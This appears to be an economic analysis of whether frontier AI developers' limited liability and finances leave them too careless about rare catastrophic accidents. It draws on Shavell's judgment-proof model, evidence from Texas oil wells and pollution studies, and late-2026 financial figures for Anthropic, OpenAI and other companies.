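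Among companies that already had debt, those with more debt were more likely to drop their insurance, even though more debt brings distress closer and ought to make insurance more attractive. This result is more worrying for potential victims. Beatty and colleagues attribute it to limited liability, since shareholders of an indebted company pay a smaller part of a very large claim.

Other studies have conflicting findings about financially weak companies. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that companies closer to insolvency bought more terrorism cover. *Financing Constraints and Risk Management* (Bustos, Engist and colleagues, 2022) used data on about 34,000 mostly small, private firms in Sweden to compare otherwise similar firms on either side of a credit-rating cut-off. Those with worse access to finance spent 5 to 14 percent more on insurance. But Rampini and his coauthors found that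 financially constrained airlines hedged less against fuel prices, and that hedging fell sharply as an airline approached distress. They argue that a hedge is itself a promise to pay, so the company has to back it with collateral it would rather use for borrowing.

The type of insurance may explain part of the disagreement. Terrorism insurance covers the company's own buildings, which lenders often want insured, and 78 percent of the real estate companies in Michel-Kerjan's sample bought it. Liability insurance pays people the company has harmed, and neither shareholders nor secured lenders gain much from it once the company is insolvent. If this is right, we can infer little from the Swedish and terrorism results about whether a financially weak developer would insure against harm to the public.

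Firms' insurance purchases seem to depend less on price than a strict calculation of expected costs would suggest. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent rise in the price of terrorism insurance reduced the amount bought by only 1 to 2.5 percent. They think risk-averse managers may be the reason, but they had no data on managers' shareholdings to test this.

### Options, rivalry and optimism

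Managers' pay can also make them less careful than the owners would like. A stock option gives a manager the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share rises above that price but can never be worth less than zero.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $120, and there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cut the price to $60. The owners' expected loss is 60 cents a share, so they want a precaution that would prevent the accident for 50 cents a share. An executive with options to buy at $100 would lose $20 per option in the accident, which is an expected loss of 20 cents. The precaution would certainly lower the share price, and so the value of each option, by 50 cents. An executive paid mainly in options would therefore skip a precaution that the owners would choose.

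In the insurance crisis, the effect was strongest for options whose fixed price was above the current share price. An increase of one standard deviation in these options lowered the probability of keeping insurance by about 25 percentage points, although this estimate was only weakly significant. Employees who own ordinary shares bear the full loss when the price falls, so pay in shares should make them more cautious than pay in options.

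Competition also pushes companies to take less care. Trout uses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail either because an accident bankrupts it or because its business does badly. If accidents are the main threat, the wish to survive can lead the company to take more care than is efficient. If poor profits are the main threat, each dollar spent on safety makes failure more likely, and the company takes even less care than a judgment-proof company otherwise would. Trout thinks poor profits are the main threat to AI start-ups, since falling behind their rivals is a more immediate danger than a rare disaster. He cites studies in other industries that link low operating margins to less safe products and more workplace injuries.

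Competition rewards some safety work, such as reducing factual errors, because customers will pay for a more accurate model. Customers will pay much less to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that mostly harms other people.

Founders may also underestimate the danger. Trout describes research finding that people tend either to exaggerate very small probabilities or to treat them as zero, and that optimists accept estimates of the average risk but believe their own risk is lower. Older companies in industries that have already had disasters tend to manage such risks better, but a young industry has few such companies. A large personal stake might make a founder more cautious, but only if the founder believes an accident could happen.

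### How caution should change with the size of the loss

For the example developer, worth $1,000bn, these costs depend on the size of the harm. The table leaves out insurance and assumes the developer pays for all the harm it causes. A $0.5bn loss changes none of its plans. The $20bn loss leads to the investment cuts described above. With a $150bn loss, the developer has to raise about $70bn from nervous investors, and the example assumes that departing staff and customers destroy a tenth of its $910bn of expected future profits.

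| Harm caused | Owners' total loss | Worth paying to remove a 1 percent chance | Compared with expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $5m | equal |
| $20bn | $22.1bn | $221m | 1.1 times |
| $150bn | $241bn | $2.4bn | 1.6 times |
| $2,000bn | $1,000bn | $10bn | half |

A company should be roughly neutral about losses it can pay from spare cash, and insure them only if the insurer's services justify the premium. It should be most cautious about losses that it would survive but that would force it to raise capital or drive away the people it depends on. Once the harm exceeds the value of the company, its owners have no financial reason to care how much larger it gets, though they would still pay to prevent an accident that would ruin the company.

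Preventing the $150bn loss is worth more to the owners than insuring against it, because a liability policy might cover some of the damages but would not bring back researchers or customers who had left.

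## How limited liability weakens the incentive to prevent large losses

The example developer's owners would pay about $10bn to eliminate a 1 percent chance of causing $2,000bn of harm, although the expected loss to victims and owners together is $20bn. A company can rarely remove a danger altogether, so it decides how much to spend on making an accident less likely. Shavell gave the standard account of how limited assets distort that decision in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He pointed out that someone with $30,000 has as much to fear from a $30,000 judgment as from a $100,000 one, because either would take everything.

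### How much a company spends on care

Write x for what a company spends on care, p(x) for the resulting chance of an accident, H for the harm an accident would do and V for the most its owners can lose. Under strict liability, a company whose owners are neutral towards risk chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × min(H, V),

where min(H, V) is the smaller of the two amounts. Everyone together would do best if the company minimised x + p(x) × H instead. The two problems have the same answer as long as V is at least as large as H.

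Suppose that p(x) = 0.01/(1 + x), with x in billions of dollars. A company that spends nothing has a 1 percent chance of an accident. The first $1bn halves that chance, and each further billion does less. More care pays until the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when

x = √(0.01 × min(H, V)) − 1.

If this is negative, the company spends nothing. For a harm of $2,000bn, the formula gives the following results.

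| Most the owners can lose | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000bn or more | $3.5bn | 0.22% | $4.5bn | $7.9bn |
| $1,000bn | $2.2bn | 0.32% | $6.3bn | $8.5bn |
| $50bn | nothing | 1% | $20bn | $20bn |

The owners with $50bn at stake spend nothing because even the first dollar of care would save them only 50 cents. In this example, the owners of any company worth less than $100bn would also spend nothing. Shavell proved more generally that an injurer takes no care if its assets are below some level, and that above this level care rises with assets.

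In the middle row, the owners can lose only half of the harm, yet the total cost is just $0.5bn above the lowest possible figure, because the first dollars spent on prevention bring most of the benefit. The gap is much larger when the harm is many times what the owners can lose. If the accident would do $20,000bn of damage, the company worth $1,000bn still spends $2.2bn, although $13bn would be best, and the total cost is about $65bn instead of $27bn.

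All of this depends on how well extra safety spending works, which nobody knows for frontier AI. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks that if developers' maximum liability rose much above, say, $200bn, they would hardly take more care and would instead do less of the risky activity. In the formula above, by contrast, raising the stake from $200bn to $1,000bn increases spending on care from $0.4bn to $2.2bn. If Trout is right, the owners of a company worth $1,000bn already have enough at stake to pay for nearly every precaution worth taking. But he gives no data for the $200bn figure, so it is better to treat it as a guess.

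Limited liability also affects how much risky activity a company takes on. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100m builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it counts only the $100m it could lose. Suppose the example developer can train a model that would earn $6bn before the cost of care and accidents. The developer counts $2.2bn for care and $3.2bn for its own expected losses, so it expects to gain about $0.7bn and goes ahead. But care and the expected harm to everyone total $8.5bn, so the project leaves society $2.5bn worse off.

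Insurance could in principle correct this, since an insurer covering the whole $2,000bn would charge for the whole risk. But the owners have no reason to buy such a policy, because about half of the premium would pay for damage they would never have to bear. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral injurer with assets below the possible harm buys no insurance. This fits with indebted manufacturers being quicker to drop liability insurance in the 1980s.

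### Shares as an option

Shareholders can pay the company's debts and keep the rest, or walk away if it owes more than it is worth. Their shares therefore work much like an executive's stock options, except that the option is to keep the whole business, at the price of its debts. Options become more valuable when outcomes are more spread out, because the holder keeps the extra gains and escapes the extra losses.

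Limited liability gives owners a reason to prefer rare, enormous accidents to more frequent, smaller ones. Suppose a developer worth $1,000bn can release a model in one of two ways. A gradual release carries a 10 percent chance of $200bn of harm, and a sudden release carries a 1 percent chance of $2,000bn. The expected harm is $20bn either way. The owners expect to lose $20bn from the gradual release but only $10bn from the sudden one, since an accident can't cost them more than the company is worth. They would prefer the sudden release even if its chance of disaster were 1.9 percent, which would raise the expected harm to $38bn.

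Owners who fear ruin might make up for some of this lost incentive, but diversification takes that fear away. The next table shows what the developer's owners would pay to remove a 1 percent chance of each loss, assuming a relative risk aversion of 2. It leaves out any damage the accident does to their other investments.

| Part of owners' wealth in the company | To remove a 1% chance of $20bn of harm | To remove a 1% chance of $2,000bn of harm |
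|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $0.2bn | $10bn |
| 50 percent | $0.2bn | $20bn |
| 80 percent | $0.2bn | $48bn |
| *Expected harm* | *$0.2bn* | *$20bn* |

To prevent the $20bn loss, all three groups of owners would pay about what the risk costs society. To prevent the $2,000bn loss, owners with half of their wealth in the company would pay roughly all of the expected harm, while the diversified owners would pay half. The diversified owners can therefore bear the smaller loss most easily but have the least private reason to prevent the larger one.

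That doesn't make concentrated ownership a remedy, because the match at 50 percent is a coincidence of the numbers. Owners with 80 percent of their wealth at stake would pay more than twice the expected harm.

### What owners can lose and what victims can collect

A company that can't pay for an accident can still have a reason to avoid one, because its incentive depends on what its owners stand to lose before the accident, not on how much is left afterward to compensate victims.

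Most of the example developer's value is expected future profits. These count in full towards the owners' incentive to prevent an accident, because the owners lose them whether they go to the victims or disappear. In both versions of the $2,000bn accident described earlier, the owners lose $1,000bn, so they spend the same $2.2bn on preventing it. The victims collect about $1,000bn in one version and $91bn in the other.

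Debt can separate the two in the opposite direction. Take a business worth $1,000bn that owes its lenders $950bn. The owners have only $50bn to lose, so they spend nothing on care. If an accident does $2,000bn of harm, the business keeps its value and the victims rank equally with the lenders, the victims still receive about $680bn. This company pays its victims far more than a debt-free company whose profits vanish, yet its owners do nothing to prevent the accident. (The lenders stand to lose a great deal here, and if they understood the danger they might insist on precautions as a condition of the loan.)

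Market value is therefore a reasonable first measure of a developer's incentive to prevent losses, but a poor measure of how much it could pay. Policies can also help with one of these problems but not the other. Shavell notes that insurance bought by potential victims, or a public fund, can compensate people without giving injurers any reason to be careful. Compulsory liability insurance can even weaken the incentive to take care. If the insurer can't observe how careful the company is, and so can't adjust the premium, victims are fully covered but the company in Shavell's model takes no care.

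### Negligence and strict liability

The calculations so far assume strict liability, but a negligence rule can give a judgment-proof company a much stronger incentive to prevent losses. J. S. Summers made this point in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) for risk-neutral injurers who can't buy insurance, and Shavell extended it to risk-averse injurers.

Suppose courts require developers to spend the efficient amount on care, $3.5bn. A developer that does so owes nothing if an accident happens, so its total cost is $3.5bn. Its cheapest negligent option is to spend $2.2bn on care and face an expected loss of $3.2bn, or $5.3bn in all. It will therefore meet the standard, even though its owners would bear at most half of the harm. In this example, any company worth more than $500bn would do the same.

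The result depends on how courts treat causation. A court may excuse the developer if the accident would have happened even with proper care. A negligent developer then pays only for the extra accidents its negligence causes. Its expected loss drops from $3.2bn to $0.9bn, so negligence costs it $3.1bn in total, which is less than the cost of meeting the standard. *Disappearing Defendants V. Judgment Proof Injurers* uses similar reasoning to argue that a negligence rule is better than strict liability only under certain conditions.

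Courts would also need to know which precautions a developer could sensibly be expected to spend $3.5bn on, which is difficult in an industry whose safety methods change every few months. A developer that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the victims are not compensated and the developer has no reason to consider those accidents when it decides how many risky projects to start.

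### Costly care, rescues and harms beyond the reach of courts

Shavell simplifies by treating care as effort, so taking care doesn't reduce a company's assets. If care costs money, having few assets can sometimes lead a company to take more care. If an accident would wipe out the company, the money it spent on safety would have been lost anyway, so the owners effectively pay for safety only if no accident happens.

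Suppose a contractor with $10m has a 30 percent chance of causing $12m of damage, and a $1m precaution would cut that chance to 22 percent. A rich contractor would refuse the precaution because it saves only $0.96m in expected damages. The contractor with $10m would buy it because it raises the amount they end up with, on average, from $7m (70 percent of $10m) to $7.02m (78 percent of $9m).

Randolph Beard studied this effect in 1990 and concluded, according to Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999), that wealthy firms may or may not be safer than small ones when the size of the damages is uncertain. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence does, which reverses Shavell's ranking. However, the owners' discount on safety spending equals the chance of the accident, which is 30 percent for the contractor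 but only about a third of a percent for the developer, so the discount adds little incentive to prevent rare disasters.

A government rescue may further reduce the owners' stake. Economists call this charity hazard, and Trout lists it among the distortions that can leave a company too careless. The owners' incentive is unchanged if the state pays the victims but lets the old shares become worthless, because the owners lose as much as before. But if they expect the state to save the company with their shares intact half of the time, their stake falls from $1,000bn to an average of $500bn. Spending on care then drops from $2.2bn to $1.2bn, and the chance of an accident rises from 0.32 to 0.45 percent.

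If an AI accident killed most people or destroyed the legal system, nobody would collect damages, however rich the developer had been. The owners would lose their wealth and probably their lives whether or not they were liable, so liability can reduce such a risk only indirectly, for example if precautions against ordinary accidents also make the worst ones less likely. According to Trout (2024), the literature on AI liability had largely ignored catastrophes, with Gabriel Weil's work from the same year as the exception.

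### Evidence from chemicals and oil wells

No developer has yet caused an accident large enough to test the theory, so the evidence comes from other dangerous industries. One prediction is that companies will move risky work into firms with few assets to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this shift in the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts and legislatures were making companies liable for more of the diseases caused by hazardous work. They link the new liability rules to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors.

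Alberini and Austin recount the case of the pesticide Kepone. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8m, but the firm was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

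Ringleb and Wiggins studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure, which gives a firm plenty of time to close before anyone sues. An AI accident, however, might do most of its damage within days. They also measured where companies put dangerous work, so their results don't directly show whether the new small firms were less careful.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, comes closer to measuring how much care firms take. Texas oil and gas producers must plug wells they have finished using, but a bankrupt producer can leave this to the state. A 2001 law made every producer post a bond or similar guarantee, so that an outside firm would pay some of the cost if the producer failed. Guarantors charge risky producers more, so a producer with few assets now had to pay for part of the risk in advance.

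Producers came under the rule at different times between March 2002 and February 2003, as each renewed its annual license in a month the regulator had assigned. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers already under the rule with that of producers not yet under it.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving the industry | 28.3% in the year the rule arrived, 16.5% the year before |
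| Largest fifth of producers leaving the industry | 7.1%, compared with 7.0% |
| Output of the smallest 80 percent of producers | about 5% lower |
| Abandoned wells per lease among departing producers | 65% lower |
| Violations of water protection rules | 25% lower |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active rig | 69% lower |

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that large producers' violation rate did not change meaningfully, while small producers' violations fell noticeably and the small producers with the worst records left the market. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. The model predicts this if the small producers had been drilling partly at other people's expense.

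The figures for violations and blowouts are less reliable than those for output because they come from comparing Texas before and after the legislature acted. When Boomhower also compared blowouts in Texas with those in neighboring Louisiana, which had no such rule, the estimated fall was smaller but still large, at 51 percent.

The smallest fifth of these producers had revenues below about $27,000 a year, so the percentages should not be applied to a frontier developer. But the size of the possible harm relative to the owners' stake matters in both cases. A developer worth $1,000bn resembles the large producers when the possible harm is $20bn, and the small ones when it is $20,000bn.

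The rule did not end the problem in Texas. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports a growing backlog of abandoned wells and says that any update to the bond requirements would require legislative action. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that when the oil company Weatherly went bankrupt, the state had to cover almost all of a $10m shortfall in plugging costs. Weatherly had paid its top executives $8.6m the year before.

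Large corporations respond to limited liability too. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary's pollution. Some regional appeals courts had applied a rule less favorable to parents, so the decision changed the law in only some parts of the country. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used this regional difference and found that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic emissions. These subsidiaries spent less on pollution control, and the paper found no evidence that they produced more. The effect came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, for which the parent's money had mattered most.

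Of these studies, Akey and Appel's is the best evidence that limited liability leads firms to take less care, rather than changing which firms do the work. The effect is modest, but the study measures routine pollution. A rare catastrophe leaves a far larger share of the harm uncompensated, and studies of everyday emissions cannot show how owners respond to that.

### The case for limited liability

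Limited liability has lasted for more than 150 years, and Akey and Appel note that people often credit it with helping economies grow and capital markets develop. Its best-known economic defense is Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel's *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985).

Much of the argument for limited liability concerns diversification. If creditors could pursue any shareholder for all of a company's debts, someone with $2,000 in each of a hundred companies could lose their house to the debts of any one of them. Investors would protect themselves by holding few companies and watching them closely. They would also have to watch one another, because each shareholder's exposure would depend on whether the others could pay. Limited liability shields shareholders from losses beyond what they invested, so a household can safely put a little money into hundreds of businesses it knows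 nothing about.

Easterbrook and Fischel add that limited liability makes shares easier to trade. A share is worth the same to a rich buyer as to a poor one, since creditors can't pursue the rich buyer for more. The shares then have a single market price that reflects the company's prospects, and an outsider who thinks the managers are doing badly can buy enough shares to replace them. Managers can also take on risky but worthwhile projects without risking shareholders' homes. These benefits are substantial, but they are strongest as an argument against a rule that lets creditors collect everything from whichever shareholder is richest.

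Limited liability is easiest to defend when the people who bear the unpaid debts have agreed to do so. Suppose a bank lends a company $100 for a year and sees a 5 percent chance of getting nothing back. It will charge about $5.30 to cover that risk, on top of ordinary interest. If the company reduces the chance to 1 percent, the charge falls to about $1. The owners therefore pay for the risk of default in advance and gain by reducing that risk, even though they will owe nothing more if the company defaults. The bank can also refuse the loan or write safety conditions into the contract.

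Tort victims have none of these protections, and most of the people who would lose electricity or savings in an AI accident do not know they are exposed. Easterbrook and Fischel acknowledged this problem but argued that companies often buy liability insurance anyway, partly to protect managers and others whose livelihoods depend on the firm. But insurance bought for that purpose only has to be large enough to keep the company in business, and any coverage beyond that would mainly benefit victims.

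Some possible victims have a contract with the developer. A bank that uses the developer's model, for example, can ask for a lower price, a promise of compensation or proof of insurance. A bank that has never dealt with the developer has no chance to ask for such terms before an AI agent breaks into its systems.

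## How large a loss frontier developers could pay

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors paid a price that made the whole company worth $1.5tn, but victims with $1.5tn of claims would collect far less. A developer's capacity to pay can mean any of these four amounts:

- its market value;
- its cash and liquid assets, meaning money in the bank and investments it can sell within days;
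- the new capital it could raise once investors know about the accident;
- the price buyers would pay for the business, or for its parts, if it became insolvent.

### Why market value is not a fund

Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market show how loosely a company's market value is related to its cash. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each. A value of $1.5tn at that price implies about 18 billion shares, so the sale covered only about 5 percent of the company, and trading in those shares sets the price used to value the rest.

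Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell as low as $73.85 the following week, then closed at $106.45 on November 30 (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). On December 3, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave a closing price of $119.68. Between the low and that last price, Anthropic's market value rose by about $830bn, from roughly $1,330bn to $2,160bn. Anthropic received none of this increase, because a company gets money from its shares only when it issues them, not when investors trade them. After an accident, it would have to issue shares at whatever price investors would still pay.

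### Developers' finances in late 2026

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments before the share sale at $122bn, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at $131bn. The sale raised about $79bn, and seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26bn of non-voting stock. Starting from $122bn, this would bring the total to about $227bn, or as much as $240bn if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. The calculations here use $230bn.

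Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104bn for the first nine months of 2026, but nearly all of it comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As the shares became more valuable, Anthropic had to record a larger debt to the noteholders, but it paid out no cash. Mowshowitz adds that the notes have in effect already become shares.

Operating results are a better guide. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567m on revenue of $17.0bn in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974m in the second, according to a report on its amended filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic mainly blamed the change on $5.0bn of expensive short-term computing and $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program.

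Anthropic's future commitments are far larger than any of these sums. Rijo puts them at about $895bn, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic pays over about two decades and gets the use of computers in return, so these are not ordinary debts. But Tully notes that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of an earlier total of $630bn, or about $441bn. If an accident drove its customers away, it would still owe that money for computers it no longer needed.

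OpenAI is private and publishes no full accounts, so outsiders can't see how much cash it has. Other companies do much of the borrowing for the data centers it uses. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) relays reports that OpenAI raised $122bn in March and another $11bn in November, and that it had committed more than $665bn to chips and data centers. Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, was about $50bn at the end of September.

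SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public in June and raised $75bn. It could still sell rockets and satellites if customers abandoned its AI models.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can draw on cash from their older businesses. Their annual reports show that operations generated about $165bn at Alphabet, $140bn at Amazon and $116bn at Meta in 2025, and $136bn at Microsoft in the year to June 2025. Alphabet had about $47bn of long-term debt at the end of 2025 and Meta had about $59bn, so either could in principle repay its debt with one year's operating cash.

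China's Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, had about $82bn of cash and other liquid investments in March 2025. American victims might struggle to collect from it, because Chinese courts do not readily enforce American judgments.

| Company | Value | Cash and liquid investments | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.5tn (share sale, Nov 2026) | about $230bn after the sale | $33bn (nine months to Sept 2026) |
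| OpenAI | $1.25tn (private funding, Nov 2026) | not public | $50bn (annualized, Sept 2026) |
| SpaceX with xAI | $1.77tn (share sale, June 2026) | at least $75bn raised in June | not compared here |
| Alphabet | low trillions (mid-2025) | $127bn (Dec 2025) | $403bn (2025) |
| Amazon | low trillions (mid-2025) | $123bn (Dec 2025) | $717bn (2025) |
| Microsoft | low trillions (mid-2025) | $95bn (June 2025) | $282bn (year to June 2025) |
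| Meta | low trillions (mid-2025) | $82bn (Dec 2025) | $201bn (2025) |
| Alibaba | hundreds of billions (mid-2025) | $82bn (March 2025) | $137bn (year to March 2025) |

### Raising money after an accident

Suppose a developer has cash C, and investors value the rest of its business at B. After an accident the business keeps a fraction k of that value. The most the developer can pay is then about

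C + k × B,

and it can pay that much only if investors agree about k and have time to put the money in. Market value is C + B, so it measures capacity correctly only if the accident leaves the business unharmed. For Anthropic at its $1.5tn share-sale value, C is about $230bn and B about $1,270bn.

| Part of the business's value that survives | Most Anthropic could pay |
|---|---|
| All of it | $1,500bn |
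| Half | $865bn |
| A tenth | $357bn |
| None | $230bn |

Nobody can say in advance what k would be. A billing error that cost banks billions might barely affect k. But if one of the company's models had escaped its control, customers might leave and regulators might order the company to stop selling its best products, and k could be close to zero.

Investors may also refuse to fund a damaged company's worthwhile projects, a problem economists now call debt overhang. Stewart Myers explained why this happens in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). Suppose a developer owes victims $600bn, and its business will be worth either $500bn or $800bn, with equal probability, depending on how customers react. For $30bn it could build a data center that would add $50bn to the value of the business in either case.

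The data center is worth building because it would cost $30bn and add $50bn to the value of the business. But if the business is worth $500bn, the extra $50bn goes to the victims, whose claims still exceed everything the company has. The shareholders keep the $50bn only if the business is worth $800bn. On average they would gain $25bn by spending $30bn, so they won't build it. New investors won't fund it on ordinary terms either. The victims would gain the other $25bn. They might do better by accepting a smaller debt so that the company could invest again, but thousands of claimants with separate lawyers find it hard to agree on this.

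The problem may be worse before the courts have set the damages, because an investor who buys new shares in the first month cannot tell whether the money will fund research or compensate the owner of a ruined power station.

Investors' demand for shares changes even without an accident. OpenAI raised $122bn in March but had to extend a $20bn funding round in December, according to a Financial Times story cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026). Pritchard says about $11bn was already in, whereas three weeks earlier 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) had repeated a CNBC figure of $15bn. On either figure, investors had bought about 1 percent of the company at a valuation of $1.25tn. We can't assume they would buy 20 or 30 percent at anything like that price after a disaster.

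### What a buyer would pay for an insolvent developer

If a developer doesn't raise new capital, victims' compensation depends on what a buyer will pay for the business. Trout thinks most of the value of AI start-ups lies in algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, much of which would disappear if the company defaulted. Physical assets can be a small part of a developer's value. In mid-2025, investors valued xAI at about $80bn, while the 200,000 chips in its Colossus supercomputer, which it may not have owned, were worth around $4bn.

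Anthropic has owned even less equipment relative to its size. It rented nearly all its computing, so it spent only $482m on capital investment in the first half of 2026. A buyer would get its models, software and customer contracts, and whichever employees agreed to stay. The models might be valuable, but newer ones surpass them within months, and few buyers would want the model that caused the accident. Tully reports that Anthropic is starting to buy some of its own chips, which would give creditors more to sell, although chips lose value quickly too.

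The computing contracts could even make the business worth less than nothing to a buyer. Suppose all of Anthropic's customers left, and the company had $230bn in cash, owed $500bn in damages and had $441bn of computing contracts it could not cancel. If the suppliers claimed the full amount and ranked equally with the victims, the victims would get about $122bn. This case is pessimistic because the suppliers could reduce their claims by renting many of the machines to someone else, though that would be much harder if the accident had reduced demand for AI everywhere.

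### Liability insurance

Insurance adds little to these sums. Trout describes the main policies that might cover a developer. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay when a negligently built AI agent gives wrong information or writes faulty code, and sometimes for copyright infringement. Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury and damage to physical property. A few cyber policies might pay if an agent makes a data breach worse.

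Few of these policies mention AI. An insurer can argue that it never meant to cover losses from AI, but American courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favor. Insurance brokers therefore expect existing policies to cover most of the small AI accidents seen so far. Insurers have begun writing AI exclusions into their contracts. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, planned new exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

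Insurance coverage has older and wider gaps for catastrophes. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A long power cut or banking outage, which AI executives reportedly expect, would probably count as an infrastructure failure. Policies also limit the payment for any single mistake. If a company has a limit of $5m per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5m in total.

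Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also disclosed that insurance had not covered all of its $1.5bn copyright settlement. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. A $300m payout would cover 1.5 percent of a $20bn loss.

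### Whether developers could pay $20bn

Trout chose $20bn for his own test of whether developers are judgment-proof because he thinks it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest policies for airlines and nuclear operators are in the low billions, and a company can combine several. He found that all American property and liability insurers together had a surplus of only about $1.1tn, which is the amount by which their assets exceed what they expect to pay in claims.

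Trout concluded from mid-2025 figures that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would almost certainly be able to pay, but that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably would not. Anthropic and OpenAI were unlikely to have enough cash, so their ability to pay depended on whether their investors would put in more money or try to withdraw. He thought xAI was safer, partly because of its chips and partly because Musk was worth about $374bn. But limited liability would have let Musk refuse to pay, and he would have had a financial reason to rescue xAI only if he expected it to be worth more than the rescue would cost.

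With current figures, the answer changes for the three largest start-ups.

| Developer | Mid-2025 value and revenue | Could it pay $20bn then? | Could it pay in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $60bn, about $2bn a year | Only if investors put in more | Yes, with less than a tenth of its cash |
| OpenAI | $300bn, $3.7bn in 2024 | Only if investors put in more | Almost certainly, from cash |
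| xAI | $80bn, about $0.1bn a year | Perhaps, with its backer's help | Yes, if SpaceX pays |
| Mistral | $6bn, about $0.03bn a year | No | Probably not |

The answer for OpenAI assumes that the company still has at least $20bn, or 15 percent, of the $133bn it raised in March and November. Whether SpaceX would have to pay xAI's debts depends on how legally separate the two companies are. Mistral's revenue has probably grown since mid-2025, but $20bn was more than three times the company's value then.

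Earlier work by Gabriel Weil and by Trout himself had treated judgment-proofness as the main reason developers take too little care. After his test, Trout thinks other pressures matter at least as much, especially the race for market share, and says the conclusion surprised him. He points out that the standard model counts only a company's current assets, whereas real owners also want to keep their future profits. He also suspects that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash at all times.

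He is probably right about losses of $20bn, and his case is stronger now than when he made it. But that doesn't settle the disagreement with Weil, because $20bn is an estimate of what insurers could cover, not how much damage an AI system could do. Holding extra cash would also be a weak test for a company whose owners already had $300bn at stake, because it would add little to what they could lose. A better test would be whether Altman would act differently if OpenAI's owners were liable for all of a $2,000bn accident.

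### Losses of $100bn, $500bn and $2,000bn

Larger bills would be harder to pay for companies that rely on investors than for those with other profitable businesses. In the following table, "years" is the number of years of operating cash flow, at the company's recent rate, that would equal the whole loss, excluding interest.

| Developer | $100bn | $500bn | $2,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, from cash | Only with about $270bn of new capital | No |
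| OpenAI | Probably, with new capital | Only with more than $350bn of new capital | No |
| SpaceX with xAI | Probably, with some new capital | Doubtful | No |
| Alphabet | Yes, from cash | Probably, 3 years | Doubtful, 12 years |
| Amazon | Yes, from cash | Probably, 4 years | Doubtful, 14 years |
| Microsoft | Yes, from cash and a few weeks' earnings | Probably, 4 years | Doubtful, 15 years |
| Meta | Yes, from cash and about two months' earnings | Probably, 4 years | No, 17 years |
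| Alibaba | Probably, with some borrowing | Probably not | No |

A $100bn loss would use up more than two-fifths of Anthropic's cash. The company would survive, but it would have much less to spend on the computing it has promised to buy, and it might need new capital sooner than planned.

Anthropic could pay $230bn of a $500bn loss itself. The other $270bn is nearly twice the $141bn that Mowshowitz says the company raised in total before its public share sale. If half the value of the business survived, new investors would want about 43 percent of the company in return for providing the $270bn. If less than about a fifth survived, the remaining bill would exceed the value of the business and would go unpaid. This estimate is generous because it leaves the company with no cash to operate.

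At the share price reported on December 3, Anthropic's market value was about $2,160bn. To pay for a $2,000bn loss, it would need more than 90 percent of the value of the business to survive the accident, and it would need investors to provide about $1,770bn, which is more than the combined surplus of all property and liability insurers in the United States.

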